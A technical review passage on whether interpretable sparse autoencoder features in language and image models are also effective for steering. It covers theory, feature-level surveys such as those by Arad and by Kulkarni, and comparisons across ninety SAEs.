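The fixed matrix $A$ rotates the previous token's vector so that the model can tell it apart from the current token's. Let $v$ be the direction for toxic language. After this layer, $v$ means that the current token is toxic, and $Av$ means that the previous one was. An SAE trained on the layer's output would probably learn both directions, and a rotated copy of every other concept's direction. Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies echo features.

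Suppose a researcher looks at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the model is about to write something toxic. That token is often a harmless function word, so $Av$ is the only sign of toxicity there and therefore the best predictor. But the next word may depend much more on $v$. If it depends nine times as strongly on $v$ as on $Av$, a push along $Av$ has only a ninth of the effect of an equal push along $v$. The best intervention would probably combine the two, in proportions the researcher would have to find by experiment.

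Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy. They present their argument as plausible but speculative, and leave open whether real networks store copies this way. To test it, they suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates. They also acknowledge that the discrepancies other researchers have reported may have a simpler explanation, since a predictor can pick up on something that accompanies a behaviour without causing it.

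If echo features exist in SAEs, both $v$ and its echo $Av$ could pass an interpretability test. A passage with one toxic word activates $v$ on that word and $Av$ on the next, so a language model that reads whole passages might describe both features as "toxic language". Fuzzing could separate them because it marks individual tokens, but detection scoring could not, because the same passages activate both. A user who searched for "toxic language" would then find two features with different effects. Such pairs would weaken the correlation between interpretability and steering scores without making it negative, because one feature in each pair still steers well.

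A concept may also be split between features. Templeton and colleagues suspect that a concept normally activates several features together. If so, each feature could have an accurate name but represent too little of the concept to steer the model on its own.

### What later layers do to a push

The strongest reason to expect a gap between reading and steering is that a push has to pass through the rest of the model. Let $h$ be the residual stream at the layer where the researcher steers, and $y(h)$ the logits, which are the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along a decoder direction $d$,

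$$y(h + \alpha d) \approx y(h) + \alpha\, J(h)\, d$$

The Jacobian $J(h)$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. Each entry is the rate at which one token's logit changes with one dimension. Detection and fuzzing scores do not depend on $J$, so a feature can have a perfect interpretability score whatever the value of $J(h)\,d$.

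A readable feature may have almost no effect on the model's output. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information that an early layer used can stay there after the model no longer uses it. An SAE can learn a feature for that information and a judge can name it, but steering with it will do little. *Representation Without Control* (2026) may describe a case of this. It reports a direction in a Gemma model that tracked whether an earlier gain or loss was final or existed only on paper, including in prompts not used to find the direction. Steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

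*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that if $J v_0 = 0$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the residual stream, then adding $v_0$ to a steering vector $v$ leaves the output unchanged to first order, because $J(v + v_0) = Jv$. A nonzero $v_0$ of this kind may not exist, since a model's vocabulary is usually far larger than its residual stream. But a direction that $J$ shrinks to almost nothing would be just as useless for steering.

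Their experiments are consistent with this but do not prove it. In two models, adding a random unit vector orthogonal to a steering vector changed the measured traits by only about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average, but a random vector might have little effect on any particular trait even if $J$ had no such directions.

$J(h)\,d$ can also be large but promote tokens that do not match the feature's name. For example, Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature made the model write "school".

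The effect of steering a feature can also change with the context. Suppose that a neuron in a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot h - 5)$, and that each unit of steering raises $u \cdot h$ by 1. In a context where $u \cdot h$ starts at 7, each unit raises the neuron's output by 1. In a context where it starts at 2, steering by 2 units has no effect, but steering by 4 takes the neuron over its threshold and raises its output to 1. A real model has many thousands of such thresholds. Hoang and colleagues write that the decoder fixes the immediate change to the activations but not how that change travels through the later layers, and they found few features with the same effect in every context.

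The ReLU example also shows that the formula is reliable only for small pushes. It is a first-order approximation whose error grows roughly with the square of $\alpha$, and steering often uses much larger pushes. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) writes the same formula for SAE features and calls it "motivational only".

Duan uses similar reasoning to explain off-target effects. Each feature in a later layer is most sensitive to one direction, and a push along $d$ changes that feature in proportion to how much $d$ overlaps with that direction. If the steered feature's decoder direction overlaps with many of these directions, steering will disturb many later features at once, even if the steered feature's label is accurate.

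We can separate what later layers contribute from what the push does by itself. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the steered residual stream after the final layer as

$$h_{\text{final}} = h + \alpha d + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is everything the later layers add when the push is present. If they added the same as before, the push would reach the end of the model unchanged, and the logit lens would predict its effect well. The change from $R(0)$ to $R(\alpha)$ is the part that the logit lens misses.

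For some vectors this part seems to be small. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a measure based on the logit lens predicted which concepts could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. According to the paper, this is because the steering direction has to give a high weight to the target token.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model although the logit lens did not reveal the answer. In only 3, the logit lens revealed the answer but steering failed. The researchers had predicted that this second outcome would be more common. The two papers would be consistent if vectors for particular words act mostly through the direct path to the output and vectors for tasks act mostly through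 the later layers.

The result is a reason not to assume that most failures involve features that can be read but not steered. However, it concerns function vectors rather than SAE features, and showing up in the logit lens differs from having a clear activation pattern.

Theory also gives a reason to expect some positive relationship between interpretability and steerability. Concepts in superposition interfere with each other, so a direction that no later layer used would add interference without any benefit, and training should tend to remove it. The relationship could still be weak, because the model may use a concept only in certain contexts, only at later tokens, or only in layers before the one where the researcher steers.

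### Selecting on one score or on both

However these mechanisms combine, elementary statistics gives the consequences for anyone choosing features. Express both scores in standard deviations from their averages, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. If the relationship is linear, a feature with interpretability $z$ has an expected steering score of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{steering} \mid \text{interpretability} = z] = \rho z$$

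Features chosen for being 2 standard deviations above average on interpretability are therefore expected to be $2\rho$ standard deviations above average on steering, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.6 standard deviations. Choosing directly on steering could have yielded 2, so choosing on interpretability gives up 70% of the possible gain. With a correlation of zero, it gives up all of the gain, even though the two properties do not conflict.

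Individual features will vary widely around these averages. If both scores follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.3, about 34% of features that are 2 standard deviations above average on interpretability will be more than 1 standard deviation above average on steering, compared with 16% of all features. Selecting features this interpretable would roughly double the chance of finding one that steers well, but most of the selected features would still not steer especially well.

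Researchers should correct the correlation for measurement noise when they want to know whether the underlying properties are related. But a person choosing features has only the noisy scores, so the uncorrected correlation gives the gain they can expect.

Selecting features on both scores at once causes a different problem, because it tends to make the scores look negatively correlated among the features kept. Suppose researchers add the two scores and keep the features with the highest sums. A kept feature with a mediocre interpretability score must have a high steering score, and vice versa. The table gives the size of this effect when both scores are normally distributed and researchers keep the top tenth.

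| Correlation among all features | Expected steering score of features 2 standard deviations above average on interpretability | Correlation among the top tenth by summed score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.21 |

If researchers keep only the top tenth of features by combined interpretability and steerability score, any true correlation between the two scores below about 0.71 becomes negative. Keeping the top tenth by interpretability alone distorts the correlation less. A true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.23 but stays positive.

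Combined scores are a natural tool for choosing features. Duan, for example, ranks features by a predicted score that rewards consistent steering effects and subtracts a penalty for disturbing other features. A researcher who compared consistency with disturbance only among the top-ranked features might find a conflict that the selection had created. Duan avoids this problem by comparing the top-ranked features with the bottom-ranked ones.

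These results follow mathematically from assumptions that real scores do not fully meet. Steering scores are bounded and often cluster at zero, as they did in AxBench. The relationship between interpretability and steerability may also be nonlinear. If features below some level of interpretability never steered, and those above it varied at random in how well they steered, a single correlation would describe neither group well.

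### The cost of one concept per feature

The claim that a fixed budget forces a choice has had less theoretical attention. The closest result comes from Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, who ask what it costs to make every feature monosemantic, meaning that it stands for a single concept. They borrow two terms from the theory of data compression. An SAE's rate is its L0, and its distortion is its reconstruction error. To these they add a measure of how far features mix concepts:

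$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(1 - \max_{\ell} \cos^2(\hat{v}_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, $\hat{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the $v_\ell$ are the true concept directions. A feature that lines up with one concept contributes 0 to the sum, and a feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5.

Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on $P$ can never reduce the L0 needed for a given reconstruction error, or the lowest error achievable at a given L0. This holds for any kind of SAE, because every SAE that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so the best SAE under the strict limit cannot be better than the best under the looser one.

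The two can be equal, however, so the theorem allows the loss to be zero. The same reasoning applies to any requirement. If a minimum steering score replaces the limit on $P$, raising that minimum can never improve the best achievable interpretability. This is true whether or not interpretability and steerability conflict, so it isn't evidence that they do.

Mencattini and colleagues use a toy model to show that the cost can be greater than zero. In the model, each concept is either on or off, all concept directions are at right angles to each other, and each feature is a plain sum of one or more concepts. For a monosemantic SAE, L0 and reconstruction error then add up to the average number of concepts present. For example, if three concepts are present on average and L0 is 2, the error is 1.

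Merging concepts can reduce the error further. Take three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and an SAE with only two features, both of which may be active at once. One option is to give $j$ and $k$ a feature each. Another is to keep the feature for $k$ and replace the one for $j$ with a joint feature, which is active when $i$ and $j$ are both present and adds both back. The joint feature saves one unit of error whenever $i$ and $j$ appear together, and costs one unit whenever $j$ appears without $i$. It is the better choice when

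$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. In other words, merging reduces the error if $j$ appears with $i$ more often than without it. If most text about doses is also about medicines, a narrow SAE does better with one feature for both. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixed features are an optimal response to the data and not a failure of training.

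A mixed feature in this sense can still have a high interpretability score, because a judge could use a clear description such as "doses of medicines" to pick out the right passages. Mencattini and colleagues checked SAEBench's scores on real SAEs by comparing pairs of TopK SAEs in which one had the tighter combination of L0 and reconstruction error. Their theory predicts more mixing in that SAE, but in 89% of the pairs it had the better LLM-judged interpretability score. They take this as a sign that the score does not track polysemanticity. That inference goes further than their theorem, which is about the best possible SAE within each limit, and a trained SAE may be well short of the best.

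The toy model has a consequence for steering, although the theorems don't address it. Pushing a monosemantic feature adds one concept, while pushing a joint feature adds both of its concepts, so someone who wanted only doses would also get medicines. In this model, having one concept per feature makes steering cleaner but worsens sparsity or reconstruction. If that carries over to real SAEs, a tight budget would harm both interpretability and steerability rather than force a trade-off between them.

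The toy model leaves out most of what could separate interpretability from steerability. Its concepts are orthogonal, so a monosemantic SAE can use the same vector to detect a concept and to produce it. It also has no later layers to transform the change that steering makes. A proof that more interpretability necessarily means less steerability would have to include those layers.

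## Surveys that score every feature on both properties

Theory can't tell us how closely interpretability and steerability are related in the SAEs people use. We can measure this directly by scoring a large sample of an existing SAE's features on both properties and checking whether the same features do well on both. Researchers have done this for language models and image models. The two best-known surveys both conclude that few features are good at both, but their numbers are compatible with almost no relationship between the two properties.

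### Tokens that activate a feature and tokens it promotes

For each feature, Arad and colleagues take the top 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for its decoder direction, and call this list $\ell$. They then collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and pick out the most strongly activating token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the input score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

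An input score of 0.8 means that 80% of the activating tokens are also on the logit lens list.

For the output score, the model reads the words "In my experience," twice, once normally and once with a strong push on the feature (a steering factor of 10). Each time, Arad and colleagues find the token on the list that the model ranks highest as the next token, and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

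Here $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps more than 99% of its weight. In practice the score is close to the probability that the steered model gives the most likely token on the list. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature scores 0 and 0.81.

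The survey covered 100 random features from every layer of two models (2,600 features for Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 for Gemma 2 9B). In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Arad and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other and found that most features were high on only one score or on neither.

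The plot combines all the layers of a model, which could produce this pattern even if the two scores were unrelated within every layer. Suppose 80% of features in the early half of a model have a high input score and 5% have a high output score, while in the late half the figures are 5% and 60%. If the scores are unrelated within each half, 3.5% of all features will be high on both. Someone who knew only the overall rates, 42.5% and 32.5%, would expect 13.8%, and would wrongly conclude that a high score on one property lowers the score on the other. Separate correlations for each layer would show whether the scores are related within layers, but the published comparison is a scatter plot.

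Some features score high on both but behave oddly in steering. One feature in layer 18 of the smaller model has forms of "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering with it produced text full of the word "lenses". A similar feature for "long" produced "term". Each word was on its feature's list of 20 tokens, but lower down. The output score uses only the best-scoring token on the list, so "lenses" alone could account for the "contact" feature's score. These features resemble the "primary" feature, except that their lists include a word that often follows the top one.

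Arad and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than by chance. When a feature's input score was at least 0.1, steering tended to produce words that often accompany its top token, whether or not its output score was high. When only the output score was high, the measure was negative on average, because steering usually produced the top token itself and words seldom occur twice in a row. They suggest that features high on both scores may be less useful for steering than one would expect from their output scores. The check used only 100 to 200 pairs of words per model.

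### Clear names with low input scores

The input score in this survey measures whether the tokens that activate a feature are the same as the tokens it promotes, not how easy the feature is to name. The survey is therefore not evidence that interpretable features steer badly or that steerable features are hard to interpret. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 but a clear name, at least for its effect. Another feature with an input score of 0 promotes "crime", "corruption", "violence" and "fraud".

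In late layers, we should expect low input scores even if every feature has a clear meaning, because those layers prepare the model's prediction of the next token. A feature that promotes "hair" is useful where "hair" is likely to come next, such as after "her long blonde". The activating token would then be "blonde", which isn't on the list. An LLM judge that read the whole passage could still notice that the feature is active just before mentions of hair. Because words seldom follow themselves, a feature that helps predict the next word will rarely score high on both measures.

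Ordinary interpretability scores support this reading. Paulo and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 9B, though with larger SAEs, detection and fuzzing scores were lower in the first few layers and roughly level after that. If input scores fell because features became harder to interpret, detection and fuzzing scores should have fallen too.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then tests and revises both descriptions. They applied it to features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, using the same family of SAEs as Arad and colleagues. Among the features for which both descriptions were reliable, 70.7% had two descriptions with different meanings. Their example is a feature that is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". It would have a low input score, yet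 a person could easily say what activates it and what it does.

The 70.7% leaves out features that the agent couldn't describe reliably, so it isn't an estimate for the whole SAE. But it suggests that a name based on a feature's activations often misdescribes its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* similarly reports that descriptions written from activating texts were better at predicting activations, while those written from output effects were better at predicting the results of steering, often by up to 15% to 30%.

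The output score also misses some effects. Strong steering with the "primary" feature changed the text completely, but the feature's output score is almost zero, so "school" was evidently not on its list. Steering in an early layer passes through more layers that can transform its effect in this way. That would lower the output scores of early features even where steering with them is useful.

A different measure of steerability gives a different pattern by depth. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest multiple of a feature's decoder direction that raises a model's refusal rate on a set of safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, 2 of 75 features failed to reach that threshold at any strength tested in layer 20, about halfway through the model, compared with 46 of 100 in layer 36. Based on Arad and colleagues' output score,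 steering should have worked better in layer 36.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. Khan and colleagues chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept only those that passed a version of the output test. They also used the same range of steering strengths in both layers. Residual stream vectors usually grow longer with depth, so the same strength is a smaller change relative to the vector's length in layer 36. But refusal is a behaviour that can be worded in many ways, while the output score depends on a single next token, so the best layer for one kind of steering may well be a poor layer for the other.

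### Four groups of image features

In the largest survey, Kulkarni and colleagues scored all 65,536 features of an SAE for layer 22 of CLIP's image encoder. They measured interpretability with the CLIP-Dissect match and steerability with LLaVA's one-word answers, and counted a score as high if it was above the average for all features.

| | High steerability | Low steerability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
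| High interpretability | 12,348 (18.84%) | 13,022 (19.87%) | 25,370 |
| Low interpretability | 16,403 (25.03%) | 23,763 (36.26%) | 40,166 |
| Total | 28,751 | 36,785 | 65,536 |

Kulkarni and colleagues say that this illustrates a trade-off, and they emphasise that only about 19% of features are high on both scores. But that is slightly more than we would expect if the two properties were independent. In the whole SAE, 38.7% of features are interpretable and 43.9% are steerable, so under independence 0.387 × 0.439, or 17.0%, would be both.

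The rows of the table tell the same story. Of the interpretable features, 48.7% are also steerable, compared with 40.8% of the others. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, is

$$\phi = \frac{12{,}348 \times 23{,}763 - 13{,}022 \times 16{,}403}{\sqrt{25{,}370 \times 40{,}166 \times 28{,}751 \times 36{,}785}} \approx 0.08$$

A trade-off would make this number negative. Splitting each score into high and low loses information, so the correlation between the original scores could be somewhat larger. If both scores followed a bell curve, a phi of 0.08 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.12. Choosing features 2 standard deviations above average on interpretability would then raise their expected steering score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so interpretability would help very little in finding steerable features.

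In an appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues repeat the count with a different steering threshold and with two other models. One is LLaVA with a different image encoder, DINOv2. The other is UnCLIP, which generates an image similar to the one it is given. The expected percentages and phi coefficients below are calculated from their counts in the same way.

| Set-up | High on both | Expected if unrelated | Steerable share of interpretable features | Steerable share of other features | Phi |
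|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 18.8% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 40.8% | 0.08 |
| The same, with a lower steering threshold | 29.1% | 28.1% | 75.3% | 70.9% | 0.05 |
| LLaVA with DINOv2 | 19.8% | 18.8% | 45.9% | 41.8% | 0.04 |
| UnCLIP | 11.9% | 14.4% | 45.0% | 58.1% | −0.12 |

The lower threshold, 0.173, is the average steering score of CLIP's own neurons, while the average for the SAE's features is 0.232. Using the lower threshold raises the share of features counted as steerable from 44% to 73% but hardly changes the relationship between steerability and interpretability. The choice of threshold therefore greatly affects how many features count as good at both, but has much less effect on whether the two properties appear to conflict.

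UnCLIP is the only set-up in which interpretable features were less likely than others to be steerable. It is also the only one in which the steering score doesn't use the feature's label. The score is the average similarity between the steered image and the 16 images that activate the feature most strongly. The small positive figures for LLaVA may come entirely from using the same label in both scores. We can't be sure, because UnCLIP and LLaVA also use different CLIP models and activations from different layers.

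Even −0.12 is a weak relationship, and 45% of the interpretable features in UnCLIP were still steerable. The conflict in LLaVA could be somewhat stronger than it appears because of shared labels, but these counts give no evidence that a feature can't be both interpretable and steerable.

Steerability also seems to depend on the model that uses the features. Kulkarni and colleagues trained modified SAEs for LLaVA and UnCLIP, and 1,329 named concepts had features in both. The correlation between these concepts' steering scores in the two models was only 0.06. Some of the difference may come from the different image encoders or scoring methods. But if steerability varies this much between models, no fixed property of a concept, including how easy it is to name, could predict it well in every model.

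Features that score low on both properties evidently contribute much to representing images, in a form that neither score measures. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed features one at a time, the reconstruction error rose by an average of 0.000016 for a feature in this group, about four times as much as for one that scored high on both. They describe the low-scoring features as largely inactive, but this result makes the group harder to dismiss than the paper's main text implies.

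### The negative correlation in Gemma 2

Arad and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues for a weak negative correlation between natural-language explanations of features and the features' causal role. Paulo and colleagues' original finding is narrower, since they compared fuzzing scores with intervention scores for an SAE with about 131,000 features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They call the correlation slight and show it in a scatter plot without a coefficient.

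They excluded features active on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens. For each remaining feature, they sampled 40 short passages, spread evenly from weak to strong activations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model used 10 of the passages to write a description of what the feature promotes, and they used the other 30 to test that description.

Each score has its own description, so the design avoids the problem of shared labels, but it doesn't test whether the description of a feature's activations predicts the effect of steering. It also doesn't test how powerful a feature is, because every push disturbs the model's predictions by about the same amount. A negative correlation here means that features whose activations are hard to describe tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe, as with the feature that promotes words about reputation.

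The pattern doesn't hold throughout the model either. The final layer, like the early layers, showed little correlation, and Paulo and colleagues say the reason is unclear. But van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing scores to be unreliable, so the true relationship in layer 32 could be more strongly negative than it appears in the plot.

### Steering scores that need no label

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, score steering without a label, by measuring how narrowly a feature's effect is concentrated. Given an image and a vocabulary of 5,000 words, CLIP can assign each word a probability of describing the image. They set a feature to a high value across the whole image and add up the squared changes in those probabilities:

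$$S_f = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{v} \left(\tilde{p}_i(v) - p_i(v)\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $p_i(v)$ and $\tilde{p}_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after steering. The score is close to 1 if steering moves nearly all the probability to one previously unlikely word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words.

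Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.1. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer's SAE, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these put nearly all the probability on a single word, such as "dragon". Across the deeper layers, 10–15% of features were steerable. Kulkarni and colleagues' 44% is compatible with these figures because an above-average similarity score is a much easier test to pass.

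This survey has no interpretability score for each feature, and the steering score can't serve as one. A feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5, the same as a feature that promoted two synonyms. One feature that Joseph and colleagues examined promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach" among other words, but no single word dominated, perhaps because the right word wasn't in the vocabulary. That feature has a fairly coherent meaning, but its effect is spread across several words. Adding CLIP-Dissect scores for the same 12,000 features would allow a useful comparison, because a bad label could lower only one of the two scores.

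*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) also used no labels, and found that what a feature in a driving model responds to closely matches what it does. The researchers edited road images by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded how much each edit changed a feature's activation. Separately, they turned the feature up and measured the change in braking. Features that responded more strongly to an edit also tended to increase braking more.

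The driving result shows that response and effect can match closely for selected features and a single behaviour, but not how often they match across a whole SAE. The conditions favoured a match because the plotted features were among those that responded most to each edit, and because the right behaviour was obvious, since a car should brake for a red light or a pedestrian. There is no such agreement about what a language model should do when a feature for the word "primary" goes up.

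### What happens when someone optimises a score

All these surveys describe features as researchers found them. A correlation near zero is useful to someone choosing among those features, but it doesn't predict what would happen if researchers trained or pruned an SAE to raise one of the scores.

Suppose researchers trained an SAE to maximize fuzzing scores. Heap and colleagues found that single-token features can score well on fuzzing even in random networks, so training might produce many more of them. If those features behaved like the "primary" feature, steering would get worse, even though fuzzing and steering scores had been unrelated in the original SAE. Training might instead separate concepts that the original SAE had mixed, which could improve both scores. A survey of the original SAE would give the same results in either case.

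## Comparisons across whole autoencoders

To see how training affects both properties, researchers can train many SAEs in different ways, give each one an average interpretability score and an average steering score, and check whether the two averages rise together. If they do, interpretability scores could help researchers choose an SAE for steering, since several often exist for the same layer. This would save time, because in the largest study of this kind, scoring one SAE took about 10 minutes for interpretability and 15 to 23 hours for steering.

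Interpretability can predict steerability across SAEs even when it doesn't across the features within each one. Suppose the features of SAE A average 0.90 on interpretability and 0.20 on steering, and those of SAE B average 0.75 and 0.10. The two scores could be unrelated within each SAE, so that picking A's most interpretable features wouldn't improve steering, yet choosing the SAE with the higher average interpretability would still give the better one for steering. This happens whenever a design choice, such as how sparse the SAE is, moves both averages in the same direction.

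### Early comparisons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs on a single well-understood task. GPT-2 Small is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and has to complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model does this using the two names and their order, so Makelov and colleagues built a reference set of features by hand. Their feature for Mary as the recipient is the average activation over prompts where she is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. Subtracting that feature and adding the one for Mike makes the model behave as if Mike had been in the sentence.

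They then tried to make the same edits with SAE features, choosing the features that brought the activation closest to the altered sentence's activation, regardless of their meaning. They also scored how well each feature's activations matched a simple property of the prompt, such as the recipient's name. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts and SAEs trained on general web text had similar kinds of interpretable features. But the task-trained SAEs gave some control with edits of two to six features, while the general ones often needed 32 or more. The general SAEs gave no better control than task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random.

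Much of the shortfall against the hand-built features came from poor tuning, so this is not a clear case of equal interpretability with unequal control. A follow-up, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), searched more carefully over sparsity penalties and training checkpoints and found task-trained SAEs that almost matched the hand-built features, using edits that exchanged only two features. Sparsity predicted successful edits better than reconstruction quality did. Choosing the features to edit by their interpretation instead of by their effect on the activation still worked, but noticeably less well. In the conference version of the first paper, which has the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) revised their verdict and called the newer SAE designs competitive with the hand-built features.

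*SAEBench* widened the comparison to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual measure of progress, did not reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train small groups of features to reconstruct the activation on their own before adding larger groups. They reconstructed slightly worse than some other designs but separated concepts much better.

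Sparser SAEs (those with a lower L0) were often more interpretable, but scores on RAVEL, the causal editing test, were better at a higher L0, even above 400. A comparison of SAEs with very different sparsities could therefore show a conflict between interpretability and control that comes from sparsity alone. *SAEBench* recommends comparing designs at several levels of sparsity for this reason.

How well two scores agree also depends on which SAEs are compared. Chanin ranked SAEs on many of the *SAEBench* scores and measured agreement between the rankings with a rank correlation. The average correlation was 0.44 for four SAEs chosen to be very different, but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. Chanin also concluded that two of the suite's tests of concept separation should not be used, partly because their scores can fall as an SAE trains.

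### Ninety SAEs on three models

Wang and colleagues designed their study to answer the question directly. They trained 30 SAEs on each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), always at one layer near the middle and with 16,384 features. The 30 SAEs combine six levels of sparsity, with an L0 from about 50 to about 820, with five designs that differ in how they decide which features are active:

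- ReLU SAEs use the penalty on total activity.
- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.
- Gated SAEs separate the decision about whether a feature is active from the calculation of how strongly.

For each SAE, Wang and colleagues drew 100 random features and averaged both scores over them. The interpretability score comes from *SAEBench* and uses 14 test passages per feature, 4 that activate it and 10 random ones. A judge that always answered "none of these" would score 0.71, which leaves much of the scale below that level with little meaning. The steering score follows AxBench, with six steering factors to choose from and five test answers per feature. The judge checks the answers against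 the same description that the interpretability test used.

They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs. Take any two SAEs and ask whether the more interpretable one also has the higher steering score. If $C$ pairs agree in this way and $D$ pairs disagree, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means pairs agree as often as they disagree, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs that agree is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

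The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs. Tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), which means the interpretability and steerability rankings agreed on about 2,600 pairs and disagreed on about 1,400. Picking the more interpretable SAE from a pair would therefore give the better one for steering about 65% of the time (58% to 71% across the confidence interval), compared with 50% by chance.

Wang and colleagues call this relationship relatively weak, but Kendall's tau is usually smaller than an ordinary correlation. If both scores followed a bell curve, a tau of 0.298 would correspond to a correlation of $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, or about 0.45. SAEs one standard deviation above the mean on interpretability would then average almost half a standard deviation above the mean on steering. The relationship was much weaker across single features in the survey of CLIP, where the equivalent correlation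 was about 0.12, although the models and scores were different.

### Where the relationship holds

Wang and colleagues also calculated tau within groups of SAEs that share a sparsity level, a design or a language model.

| Group | SAEs | Tau | 95% interval | Distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 about 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | Yes |
| L0 about 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | Borderline |
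| L0 about 160 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | No |
| L0 about 320 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | No |
| L0 about 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | No |
| L0 about 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | No |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 | Borderline |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 | No |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.72 | Yes |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.65 | Yes |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.70 | Yes |
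| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.48 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.66 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.53 | Yes |

Six results differ clearly from zero, and all six are positive. The negative values for Gated SAEs and for an L0 of about 520 could easily be chance, so the table contains no good evidence of a conflict in any group. With 14 groups, a few of the positive results could be chance too. After a strict correction for the number of tests, only the results for an L0 of about 50 and for Qwen still differ clearly from zero.

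Wang and colleagues' October 2025 preprint gives the same tau values but different intervals for the groups, such as −0.37 to 0.37 for an L0 of about 50. Those intervals show the range tau would cover by chance if the scores were unrelated, not the uncertainty around the measured value.

The correlation between interpretability and steerability falls fairly steadily from 0.54 in the sparsest SAEs to around zero in the densest, which suggests that interpretability is a useful guide to steering only among sparse SAEs. This may be because dense SAEs vary less in how well they steer, so their ranking would mostly reflect noise.

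Sparsity may also explain part of the overall relationship. Across the 90 SAEs, better reconstruction went with lower interpretability (tau of −0.43 and −0.41 for two measures of reconstruction) and worse steering (−0.24 and −0.20). Reconstruction generally improves as more features are active, so sparser SAEs probably scored higher on both interpretability and steering. When Wang and colleagues averaged the tau between interpretability and steering over the six sparsity groups, it fell to 0.165, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. We therefore can't rule out that the two are unrelated among SAEs of similar sparsity. Later work found evidence that steering can succeed without a low L0, so sparsity itself may not be what makes an SAE good for steering.

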